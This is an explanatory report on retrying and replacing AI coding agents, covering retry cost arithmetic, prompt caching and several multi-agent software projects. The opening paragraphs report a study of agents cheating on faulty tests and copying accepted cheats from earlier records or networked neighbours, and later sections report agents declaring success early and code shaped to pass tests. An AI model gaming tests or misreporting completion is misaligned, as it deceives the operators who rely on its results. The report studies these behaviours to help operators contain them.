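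A fresh context reduced cheating when the work moved to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Since the second problem was new, this doesn't show that notes are safe when a replacement retries the same task, because the notes could describe the cheat that worked.

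Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

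Every problem had a test that a program could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are probably much higher than on ordinary work. They are still a reason not to show replacement agents everything. But hiding everything would lose the gains that came from offering old edits in warm restarts. A reasonable compromise is to keep rejected code in the log, where the next agent can't read it, and pass on a short account of what failed. The harness can still offer a patch from an unfinished attempt once it has checked the patch for code that targets the tests. Vaid did not test whether hiding a rejected cheat stops the copying, but it should, because an agent can't copy code it hasn't seen.

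Attempts need stricter separation when the harness will compare or count their answers. In Vaid's 256-agent networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Ten matching answers from such a network might all trace back to one agent, so the harness should keep the attempts apart until each has submitted.

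## What retries cost and how many to pay for

An operator who keeps attempts separate still has to decide how many to pay for. Every attempt costs money whether or not it succeeds, and later attempts usually help less than earlier ones.

On identical tasks they buy just as much. Suppose every attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the harness stops at the first success or after K attempts. A task then takes (1 − (1 − p)^K)/p attempts on average and ends in success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Dividing the spending by the completions gives

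cost per completion = c/p

whatever the cap. If p is 50%, one attempt per task completes half of the tasks at a cost of 2c each. Allowing a second attempt raises completion to 75% and average spending to 1.5c per task, which is still 2c per completion. An operator who thinks the first attempt is worth its price should therefore keep trying until the task is done.

### Why later completions cost more

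Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retries less likely to succeed than first attempts. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but nine out of ten of its failures are on hard tasks, so a second attempt after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time. The table continues the example to four attempts, with costs measured in attempts.

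| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per completion | Cost of each added completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 2.54 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 63.5% | 3.01 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 67.2% | 3.39 | 9.9 |

The last column is the marginal cost, which is the number of extra attempts divided by the number of extra tasks completed when the operator allows one more attempt per task. It levels off at ten attempts per extra completion, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are hard ones with a 10% success rate. If the hard tasks were impossible, it would never level off. Each completion added by the second attempt would take 12 attempts, and each one added by the third would take 112.

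Huang proves that retries cannot lower the average cost per completion if each task has a fixed success rate, attempts at it are independent and every attempt costs the same. They raise it whenever success rates differ between tasks. With two attempts, the percentage increase equals the variance of the success rates divided by the share of tasks completed, which in the example is 0.16/0.59, or 27%.

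### The measured cost of a retry

Huang then calculated the cost of retries from recorded runs of one coding agent, GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness. The agent had attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. Huang put each task's runs in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success or at the cap, and averaged the results.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Average cost per completion | Cost of each added completion |
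|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The second attempt succeeded on about 16% of the tasks that reached it, the third on 7% and the fourth on 5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four attempts would have completed 97% of them. The average cost per completion nearly doubled, but each completion added by the fourth attempt cost more than 14 times as much as one from the first.

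The $10.14 is the least certain figure. With four recorded runs per task, the fourth attempt can add a completion only on a task where exactly one run succeeded, and there were about 30 such tasks. Huang gives no margin of error for the $10.14.

Average costs also rose in two other sets of runs. In one, 12 combinations of harness, model and settings each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. Allowing four attempts instead of one typically raised the cost per completion by 77%, assuming every attempt costs the same. The other set covered four agents using Claude and GPT-5.2 models on 164 airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and the typical increase was 24%. The rise is common, but its size depends on the work and the agent. Both coding datasets use the same tasks, so they aren't independent evidence.

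These results are for cold restarts, and warm ones could do better or worse. Huang also assumes that the harness detects immediately and correctly whether an attempt succeeded. The calculation from the GPT-5 runs uses recorded costs, so it doesn't have to assume that every attempt costs the same. Retries cost about $0.48 each on average, compared with $0.42 for first attempts, because the tasks left to retry were slightly more expensive to attempt.

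### A rule for the attempt cap

If a completed task is worth V to the operator, one more attempt is worthwhile when

extra spending / extra completions ≤ V

If every attempt costs the same amount c, the marginal cost of a completion is c/m, where m is the average success rate on the tasks that reach the new attempt. The attempt is worth making if m ≥ c/V, where V is the value of a completion. If an attempt costs $0.50 and a completion is worth $10, another attempt is worth making as long as at least 5% of the remaining tasks would succeed.

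At the costs in the GPT-5 runs, an operator should allow two attempts per task if a completion is worth $5, three if it is worth $8 and at least four if it is worth $12. Deciding by average cost would lead to overspending. With four attempts, the average cost per completion is $1.32, well below $5, but going from two attempts to four on 1,000 tasks costs an extra $317 and adds 39 completions, worth $195 at $5 each.

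Under Huang's assumptions, the marginal cost never falls, so the operator can stop at the first attempt that costs more than it is worth. This rule may fail if later attempts use feedback or a stronger model, because a poor second attempt might precede a good third one. In that case, the operator should calculate the total value of completions minus total spending for each cap on attempts, and choose the cap with the highest result.

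The value V depends on what happens to a task when the agent fails it. If a developer would fix the bug instead, V is the cost of the developer's time, less the cost of reviewing the agent's patch. If nobody would, V is what the fix is worth. Important tasks may justify a higher cap than routine ones. A wrong output that passes the verifier can have a negative value, which lowers the best cap, as in the calculations by Stroebl and colleagues.

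### The hardest tasks and long runs of retries

How fast the marginal cost rises depends on how many tasks the agent almost never solves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this using the slow coverage curves that Brown and colleagues had measured. On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows, which the paper confirmed on individual mathematics problems. Across a whole set of problems, the unsolved share fell much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates remained after the agent had solved the others.

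The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts provably falls roughly as k^(−b), for large k, if the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. A smaller b means more tasks that are nearly hopeless. One model had no such group of very hard tasks, and its unsolved share fell faster than any power law in k.

When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b equals 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so doubling the attempts roughly halves it. Tasks that reach attempt r have an average success rate of 1/(r + 1), which makes the marginal cost of a completion (r + 1)c. If a completion is worth the cost of 20 attempts, the best cap is 19. If b is ½ instead, with success rates distributed in proportion to p^(−½), the marginal cost is (2r + 1)c and the best cap falls to 9.

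An operator can forecast such a curve by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks. In tests on artificial data, this method's error in estimating b was about a tenth of the error from fitting the overall curve directly. A small pilot is still too little evidence for setting a large cap. A task with a 10% success rate fails five times in a row 59% of the time, so after five failures an operator can't tell it from an impossible one.

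### Re-reading and prompt caching

Attempts differ in price, so their number leaves out much of what determines the bill. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai and colleagues recorded four runs by each of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, including the GPT-5 runs above. The coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most were input tokens, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step.

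If the context starts at s tokens and grows by d tokens per step, an attempt of n steps sends

total input = ns + dn(n − 1)/2

If an agent's context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 after each step, the model receives a total of 3.45 million tokens over 50 steps, although the final context contains only 118,000.

Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider stores its processing of text the model has already received and charges much less when the harness sends that text again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for reads from the cache. In a price list for Anthropic's older 4.5 models, text costs 1.25 times the normal input price when it is stored for five minutes and twice the normal price when it is stored for an hour.

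If the 1.25 multiple also applies to Fable 5.2 and the model writes 500 tokens per step, the 50-step attempt costs about $2.85. New text accounts for $1.18 of this, output for $1.00 and re-reading for $0.67. Without caching, the same attempt would cost $28.60. Caching normally works only up to the first difference in the context, so a harness that changes something near the beginning, such as a timestamp, at every step could lose most of the discount.

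Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, they would also be the largest cost in this example, at $1.00 of $1.82. Fable 5.2's cache reads are much cheaper relative to its other prices, so new text and output make up a larger share of the cost. An operator should therefore recalculate costs after a price change, even if the agent works the same way.

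Restarting also means paying full price to reopen files that a continued attempt could re-read at the cached price. The new attempt may still save a little by reusing the cached instructions and tool descriptions. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that models don't share caches, so switching to another model loses even that saving.

Delays can be expensive too. If the agent waits twenty minutes for a test suite, a five-minute cache will have expired. By step 50 of the example, storing the context again costs $1.18, while reading it from the cache would have cost about two cents.

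### Uneven costs

The same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the largest differences reached a factor of 30. The expensive runs weren't reliably more successful, and they often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

Failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Retries go mainly to tasks that are hard to solve, so multiplying the average cost of a first attempt by the number of attempts can underestimate the total cost.

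Records of earlier runs are the best basis for forecasting token use. When Bai and colleagues asked models to inspect a task and predict their own token use, the predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use and were consistently too low. Human ratings of task difficulty were also weak predictors.

The operator should use the mean cost in those records rather than the median. *EditPPT* (2026) reports that an agent for editing slides, running on GPT-6 Sol, had a median cost of $0.142 per task but a mean of $0.429. A budget for 1,000 such tasks based on the median would be $142, but the tasks would cost about $429.

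### Checking, waiting and machines

Each attempt also needs a check and a machine to run on. If these cost v per attempt, the cost per completion on identical tasks becomes (c + v)/p. The added cost v is almost nothing when the check is a test suite that runs in seconds, but it can be far larger than the cost of the model when a person reads every output.

*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) includes review in the cost of image editing. It assumes that a reviewer earns $50 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each image, or about $0.28 per image. The models cost between $0.03 and $0.17 per image. With up to four attempts, a successful edit cost $1.42 with Seedream 4.0, which costs $0.03 per image and succeeded on 36% of attempts. A successful edit cost $0.66 with Riverflow 2, which costs $0.15 per image and succeeded on 83% of attempts.

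Without the review time, Seedream becomes cheaper, at about $0.14 per successful edit compared with $0.23 for Riverflow. Chan and Allen work for the company that makes Riverflow, which is a reason for some caution about its success rate, but the arithmetic holds for any two models with these prices and success rates. Reading a code patch usually takes much longer than looking at a picture, so review time should favour reliable models even more in software.

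Waiting is harder to price. Sun and colleagues valued the time a model spends generating text at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, waiting accounted for over 80% of GPT-5.6 Terra's total cost on a set of terminal tasks, at every setting they compared. The rate is reasonable for a programmer who watches the agent work, but it greatly overstates the cost of attempts that run overnight or while the programmer does something else.

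Parallel attempts reduce the wait but cost more. In the 90/10 example, running two attempts at once completes the same 59% of tasks as running them in sequence, but it uses two attempts per task instead of an average of 1.5. The operator also needs twice as many containers running at the same time. Whether the shorter wait is worth the extra half attempt depends on the deadline.

How the operator divides a fixed budget across problems also matters. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) counts both generated answers and verifications toward the budget. On one set of problems, dividing the budget evenly succeeded in only 88% of trials, because easy problems received as much as hard ones. Sequential retries avoid some of this waste by stopping as soon as a task succeeds.

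### Many cheap attempts or a few strong ones

Cost per completion is also a way to compare models. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide a model's cost per attempt at a problem by its probability of solving it. The result is infinite if the model never succeeds, so they compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert and use the lower of the two.

Their data covers models from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost about a 400th as much per correct answer as OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the average cost with an expert as the fallback was $15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Llama cost more because it failed so often that the expert had to solve most of the problems. Majority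 voting and asking a model to revise its own answers rarely improved results enough to justify their cost.

The cost of checking each attempt can change which model is cheaper. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, while a strong one costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. On average, the cheap model costs $0.80 per success and the strong one $1.25. If each attempt also needs a $1 check, the figures become $4.80 and $2.50. The strong model is cheaper once a check costs more than about $0.16.

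List prices are a poor guide to c. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more on the same questions, mainly because it generated many more reasoning tokens. A revised version of the paper, covering 12 kinds of task, puts the share of reversals at 32%. These are costs per question, which still have to be divided by the success rate to get the cost per success.

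Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily save money either. On tasks it solved at every reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning. Running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

### Starting cheap and switching after a failure

An operator can also try the cheap model first and use the strong one only if it fails. If the cheap attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, and the strong attempt costs b, the average cost is a + (1 − p)b. This is less than b when

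a/b < p

Trying the cheap model first therefore saves money if its success rate is higher than its price as a fraction of the strong model's. In the example above, the cheap model costs 20% as much as the strong one and succeeds 25% of the time, so trying it first saves five cents per task. If every attempt also needed a $1 check, trying the cheap model first would cost 70 cents more per task than starting with the strong one.

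Sun and colleagues tested this on eight models, starting each at its lowest reasoning level and retrying at its highest only after an outside check found a failure. On all four sets of tasks, this solved at least as many problems as a single attempt at the highest level. The typical saving was 25% on AIME problems, 42% on GPQA science questions and 16% on SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks.

On the terminal tasks, all eight models solved more problems, but only four became cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17%. Part of this improvement comes from having a second attempt. The comparison was with one attempt at the highest level, so it doesn't show that starting low solves more problems than two attempts at the highest level would. When the models chose their own level from the task description, they didn't consistently do better than a random choice.

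After a cheap model fails, its original success rate overstates the chance that a retry will work. *RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image editing, with AI models as judges, and found that a retry succeeded only 17–53% as often as a first attempt, depending on the model and judge. One fast model succeeded on 67% of edits on its first try, but when it retried the edits it had failed, it succeeded on only 15%. Another model succeeded on 45% of those same failed edits.

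After every failure, the operator should compare the options again by dividing each one's computing time by its success rate, using success rates from records of tasks with the same history of failures. On one set of edits, retrying the fast model after one failure took 110 seconds of computing per success, and switching to the slower model took 114. After two failures, retrying the fast model took about twice as much computing time per success, so switching was clearly better.

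This comparison gives the best order only if the models fail independently of each other. In practice, one model's failure suggests that the task is hard, so another model is also more likely to fail. The slower model succeeded on 73% of all edits, but on only 44% of those that the fast model had failed once. Cui and colleagues therefore calculated the best next action, which could be giving up, after every combination of failures. With an average of 50 seconds of computing per edit, this plan succeeded on 88.8% of edits with English instructions, compared with 81.7% for retrying a single model. The study doesn't cover coding, where attempts take longer and models may share more of their failures.

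### A budget with review time

A budget for 1,000 bug reports can be based on the GPT-5 runs. The completion rates and token costs come from Huang's calculation, and the other figures are assumptions. Tests and machines cost $0.25 per attempt. A developer costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to review a patch or an hour to fix a bug that the agent doesn't. The budget also assumes that the tests never accept a bad patch or reject a good one, so the developer reviews only the successful attempt on each bug.

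| Attempts allowed | Tokens | Tests and machines | Review | Fixing the rest by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 | $250 | $5,970 | $24,180 | $30,820 |
| 2 | $610 | $350 | $6,610 | $20,340 | $27,910 |
| 3 | $770 | $440 | $6,850 | $18,900 | $26,960 |
| 4 | $930 | $510 | $7,000 | $18,000 | $26,440 |

Four attempts are the cheapest option in the table, and tokens make up less than 4% of the total cost. Each completion saves the operator $50 by replacing an hour of work with a ten-minute review. A fifth attempt would cost about $0.73, so it would pay for itself if it succeeded on more than about 1.5% of the remaining bugs. Its success rate is unknown because only four runs were recorded.

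The best cap drops to one attempt if the project has no usable tests and the developer has to review every attempt. With the same $0.25 for machines, the total is $34,850 with one attempt, $35,330 with two and $40,010 with four. A second attempt would save money only if a review took less than about nine minutes.

A stronger model could be worth a much higher price in either case. Suppose one fixes 80% of the bugs on its first attempt. With reliable tests, using it once per bug costs less overall than four GPT-5 attempts if its tokens cost under about $6.20 per attempt, roughly 15 times the cost of the first GPT-5 attempt. If the developer reviews every attempt, using it once costs less overall than a single GPT-5 attempt if its tokens cost under about $12.60.

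## Running many replaceable agents on one software project

The budget for 1,000 bug reports treats every bug as a separate job, but all the accepted patches go into the same program. If the verifier rejects a bad patch, the operator loses only the money spent on that attempt, but if it accepts one, the mistake stays in the shared code, where later agents read it, copy it and build on it. If 1% of accepted patches contain a fault that no test detects, then after 1,000 patches the program has about ten such faults, and the chance that it has none is 0.004%. Using fresh agents doesn't solve this by itself, because each of them starts from the faulty code.

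Agents can also spoil each other's work when none of them has made a mistake. Each one edits its own copy, and somebody then has to merge the changes into a single version. Two changes conflict if they alter the same lines, or if one removes something that the other uses. If a change has a 1% chance of conflicting with each other change in progress, and n agents are working, it meets at least one conflict with probability

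1 − 0.99^(n − 1)

Suppose each agent submits one change, and any two changes have a 1% chance of conflicting, independent of other pairs. The chance that a given change conflicts with at least one other is then 14% with 16 agents and 95% with 300. To keep it at 14% with 300 agents, the operator would have to divide the work so that any two changes conflict only about once in 2,000 times.

### A C compiler by 16 agents

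*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a February 2026 report by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project of this kind. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor, with the aim of compiling Linux. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long, so the average session cost about $10 and contributed about 50 lines to the final code.

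Each agent ran in a version of the Ralph loop, in its own container. No agent managed the others, and they had no way to send each other messages. Each one picked its own next job, usually the most obvious one, and left notes on progress and failed approaches in the shared files. A simple system of locks kept two agents off the same job:

1. The agent claims a task by adding a small file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts only one claim, and the other agent has to choose something else.
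2. It does the work on its own copy of the code.
3. It fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, pushes the result and deletes the lock.

Conflicts were frequent even with 16 agents, but Carlini found that the agents could usually sort them out.

Most of his effort went into the tests, because the unsupervised agents would solve whatever problem the tests set. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs, and added tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. The agents had no sense of time and could spend hours running tests, so he gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could check whether it had just broken something, but the samples differed between agents. Sixteen independent 10% samples cover about 81% of the tests on average, so occasional full runs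 are still necessary.

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This approach stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

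Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again. Halving the suspect files each time reduces 1,000 files to one in about ten builds. Each agent started from different files, so they found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had handled both files in a particular pair, and these needed a further search for pairs. The method needs a finished program to compare against. Most new products have none, but a team rewriting an old system could use the old version.

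### What the compiler could do

The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three processor families, along with the PostgreSQL database, the FFmpeg video tools and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had also passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so the harness only partly explains the success.

The agents' compiler still relied on GCC in places. On x86 processors, Linux starts up with 16-bit code that has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, were buggy. Even with all optimizations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimizations off.

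Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from committing code that broke existing functions. He then tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features kept breaking code that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the compiler a competent textbook implementation, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The first major commit contained almost all of the basic architecture, so most of the 2,000 sessions filled in that structure. Lattner thought several design choices served to pass the tests rather than to handle C programs in general, so he expected the compiler to do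 poorly on code unlike its tests, and its reported bugs seemed to him to confirm this. He also saw nothing new in the design, and judged that the model had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC. The project is therefore good evidence that replaceable agents can rebuild a well-understood kind of program when they have excellent tests, but much weaker evidence that they can build products that nobody has built before.

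### Hundreds of agents on a browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried a much larger group of agents at about the same time. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted to study how agents coordinate, and chose a web browser, FastRender, as the test project. In January, Lin announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code in about a week. In February, he gave a fuller account in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describing the arrangements that had failed.

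| Arrangement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a long plan | It lost track of the work, announced success too early and got stuck on details |
| Equal agents sharing one task file, with a lock | Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did the work of about two |
| Equal agents without a lock, where an out-of-date entry fails | Agents waited less but chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts |
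| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The plan couldn't adapt, and each round waited for the slowest worker |
| A lead agent that also did the planning | It had too many duties, started too few workers, did their work itself and declared the job finished early |

Locks worked for Carlini's 16 agents but failed for Cursor's 20, and the number of agents is unlikely to explain the difference. Cursor's agents all competed for one file, whereas each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, so an agent that didn't release one held up only that task. The models and prompts also differed, and neither project tested the other's scheme.

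In the design that Cursor settled on, one planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can delegate part of the project to another planner, which can do the same. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, with no information about the other workers. It ends with a report of what it did, any concerns and any departures from the plan, which the harness passes to the planner that assigned the task. The planners keep track of the wider project, so the operator can lose a worker without losing that overview.

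Two further changes made the system faster and the code less dependable. Cursor at first had one agent check and merge everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. At the peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, that agent would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Carlini's project averaged about six sessions an hour, so one such agent could have kept up, with ten minutes for each. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. Under that requirement, one mistyped name could halt the whole project while many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's changes. Lin reports that without it, small errors appeared and soon disappeared, and the error rate stayed low and constant.

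In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine, and that most commits caused no conflict. Lin credited the planners with keeping the tasks apart. With so many agents, even a 1% chance of conflict between any two changes would have made conflict-free commits very rare, so the tasks must have been well separated.

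### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after the announcement, a developer tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) adds that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly and that recent changes had been merged despite failing automatic checks. At the peak rate, 100 commits would cover only six minutes, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the week. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that the errors were now fixed and that the failing check had been non-standard. A week later he showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it until its engine was ready.

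A program can have the constant error rate Lin describes and still almost never compile. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 hourly commits break the build, and that each break takes 12 minutes to repair on average. With ten breaks an hour, an average of two are unrepaired at any moment. If breaks occur independently, the build is clean e^(−2), or 14%, of the time. If repairs take half an hour instead, an average of five breaks are unrepaired, and the build is clean 0.7% of the time. The average number of errors stays constant in both cases. In the February account, Lin suggests a separate "green" branch for this reason. An agent regularly copies the current code there and repairs it before a release.

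The browser's design was a harder problem than the compile errors. In the same discussion as Lin's reply, a browser engineer who posts as polyglotfacto argued that the code that draws pages ignored the web standards, and that the design could never develop into a real browser engine. Cursor's chief executive had described the drawing engine as built from scratch, but a commenter called nindalf pointed to its use of existing components for reading web pages, reading style sheets and running JavaScript. Lin denied that the agents had merely connected libraries, and said they were developing several complex parts themselves. He agreed that some of the borrowed components should be removed. He had never told the agents which components they could use, and one agent had added an existing JavaScript engine so that it wouldn't have to wait for other agents to finish writing one.

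Lin also reported that an early, simpler version had an architecture that could not develop into a full browser, which he blamed on his first instructions. Replacing workers would not have fixed this. A later run reorganized the code into self-contained packages, which left the project badly broken, but the agents had it working again within days. Such a group can therefore make large structural changes, at least after somebody has recognised the need for one.

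Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then spent three days steering a single Codex agent, which wrote a basic browser in 20,000 lines with no outside Rust libraries. Cursor's agents had produced about 1.6 million lines for FastRender. FastRender attempted more, so the two aren't equivalent, but it plainly wasn't 80 times as capable, despite having 80 times as much code. Willison had been impressed by FastRender at first, but after seeing the smaller browser, he told another commenter that he was still waiting for a compelling example of a swarm.

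### Gas Town and its disposable workers

Steve Yegge built Gas Town so that one person could run 20 to 30 coding agents at once. Each agent has one of several roles, which he describes in *Welcome to Gas Town*. The Mayor talks to the user and hands out work. Workers called polecats each take a task, submit a change and shut down once it has been merged. The Refinery merges the changes one at a time. If the project has changed so much that a submitted change no longer fits, the Refinery can redo the work or ask for help. The Witness looks for stuck polecats, the Deacon checks that the system keeps moving, and a longer-lived Crew works directly with the user on jobs such as design.

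Everything that has to outlast a session is stored in Beads, a task tracker that Yegge wrote earlier. Each task has a description, a status and an owner, and Beads keeps it in Git with the code. Each role also has a permanent record, but the sessions that fill it are disposable, and Yegge calls them "cattle". Agents used to skip steps in his 20-step procedure for releasing new versions of Beads, so he made each step a separate task and linked them in order. If a session crashes at step 12, the agent in the next session finds step 12 on its list, works out what the previous one left half done, and continues. This depends on the new agent's judgement because, unlike in durable execution, nothing replays the old results.

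Agents often ignored the instruction to start work and waited for a message, so other agents had to prod them. Handovers also failed. A worker would say it had left notes for its successor, but the successor couldn't find any. Yegge added a command that reopens the old session so the new agent can ask where the notes are.

Yegge accepted a good deal of waste in return for speed: "Most work gets done; some work gets lost." Agents fixed some bugs two or three times, other fixes disappeared, and lost designs had to be redone. Losing a fix is different from discarding a failed attempt, because the operator has paid for good work. If one fix in ten disappears, each surviving fix costs about 11% more, which may be tolerable. The loss is more dangerous when the task is already marked "done", because no later agent will look at it again. The harness should therefore close a task only after finding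 the change in the merged code.

In *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, Appleton guessed that Yegge was spending $2,000 to $5,000 a month on Gas Town. She hadn't used it for serious work and found it badly designed, but thought its disposable sessions and permanent task records would outlast it. She also argued that when agents write all the code, deciding what to build becomes the slow part.

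By August Yegge had given up on Gas Town. In the passage that Willison reposted, Yegge admits that he only ever used Gas Town to build Gas Town, so its record is poor evidence about other projects. It had other problems, but the move to Opus 4.7 finally made him give up. Restarting agents didn't help, because every replacement ran on the same model and tinkered in the same way. Yegge kept the general approach, and according to his note on *Welcome to Gas City* (2026), by May he had already moved all his work to Gas City, a toolkit rewritten from Gas Town.

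### Whether small defects pile up

Mario Zechner, who wrote an agent framework called Pi, argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026) that groups like these ruin the code they work on. Zechner's argument starts with mistakes that are harmless one at a time, such as a needless function or duplicate code. People make them too, but slowly, and they clean up when the code becomes painful to work with. A large group of agents makes these mistakes much faster, and the difficulty of working with the code doesn't prompt the agents to clean it up. Each agent also sees only part of the project. As the code grows, an agent's searches find less of what is relevant, so it writes more duplicates, which make the code larger still. Agents sent to clean up have the same trouble searching. By then the owner can't trust the tests either, because agents wrote them.

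Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer who uses agents himself, cites Beads as an example in *Agent Psychosis* (2026). He says it has 240,000 lines of code for what is basically a task tracker, and calls the code quality "abysmal". He also complains that a contribution that takes a minute to request can take an hour to review properly.

Yegge points to his own projects in reply. In *Vibe maintainer* (2026), he reports handling close to 50 outside contributions a day, half of them within about 15 hours, and takes the projects' growing popularity as a sign that their quality is good enough. At Ronacher's figure of an hour each, 50 contributions a day would occupy more than six full-time reviewers, so Yegge can't have been reading them that way. Popularity is also a poor measure of defects, because a useful program can attract users while becoming harder to change. Lin offers a stronger defence,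 reporting that new agents could still navigate a million lines of code and that errors never became unmanageable.

Lin and Zechner may both be right, because they are concerned with different errors. If agents introduce u faults a day and remove a fraction r of the existing ones each day, the number of faults levels off at

u/r

With ten new faults a day, the number of faults settles at 20 if the agents remove half of them daily, and at 1,000 if they remove 1%. A compiler reports a mistyped name to every agent that builds the program, so r, the fraction removed daily, is high for such faults, and Lin's assumption that it stays constant is believable. Few tools report a duplicated function or a design that can't grow, so r is close to zero for those. If Zechner is right that searches get worse as the code grows, r also falls over time, and the number of faults never levels off.

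Carlini's project supports part of each view. The agents often reimplemented existing functions, as Zechner would expect, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. He assigned others to criticise the design, speed up the compiler and maintain the documentation. Such jobs raise r, and Lattner's description of the result as competent suggests they did some good, although they didn't prevent the late breakages.

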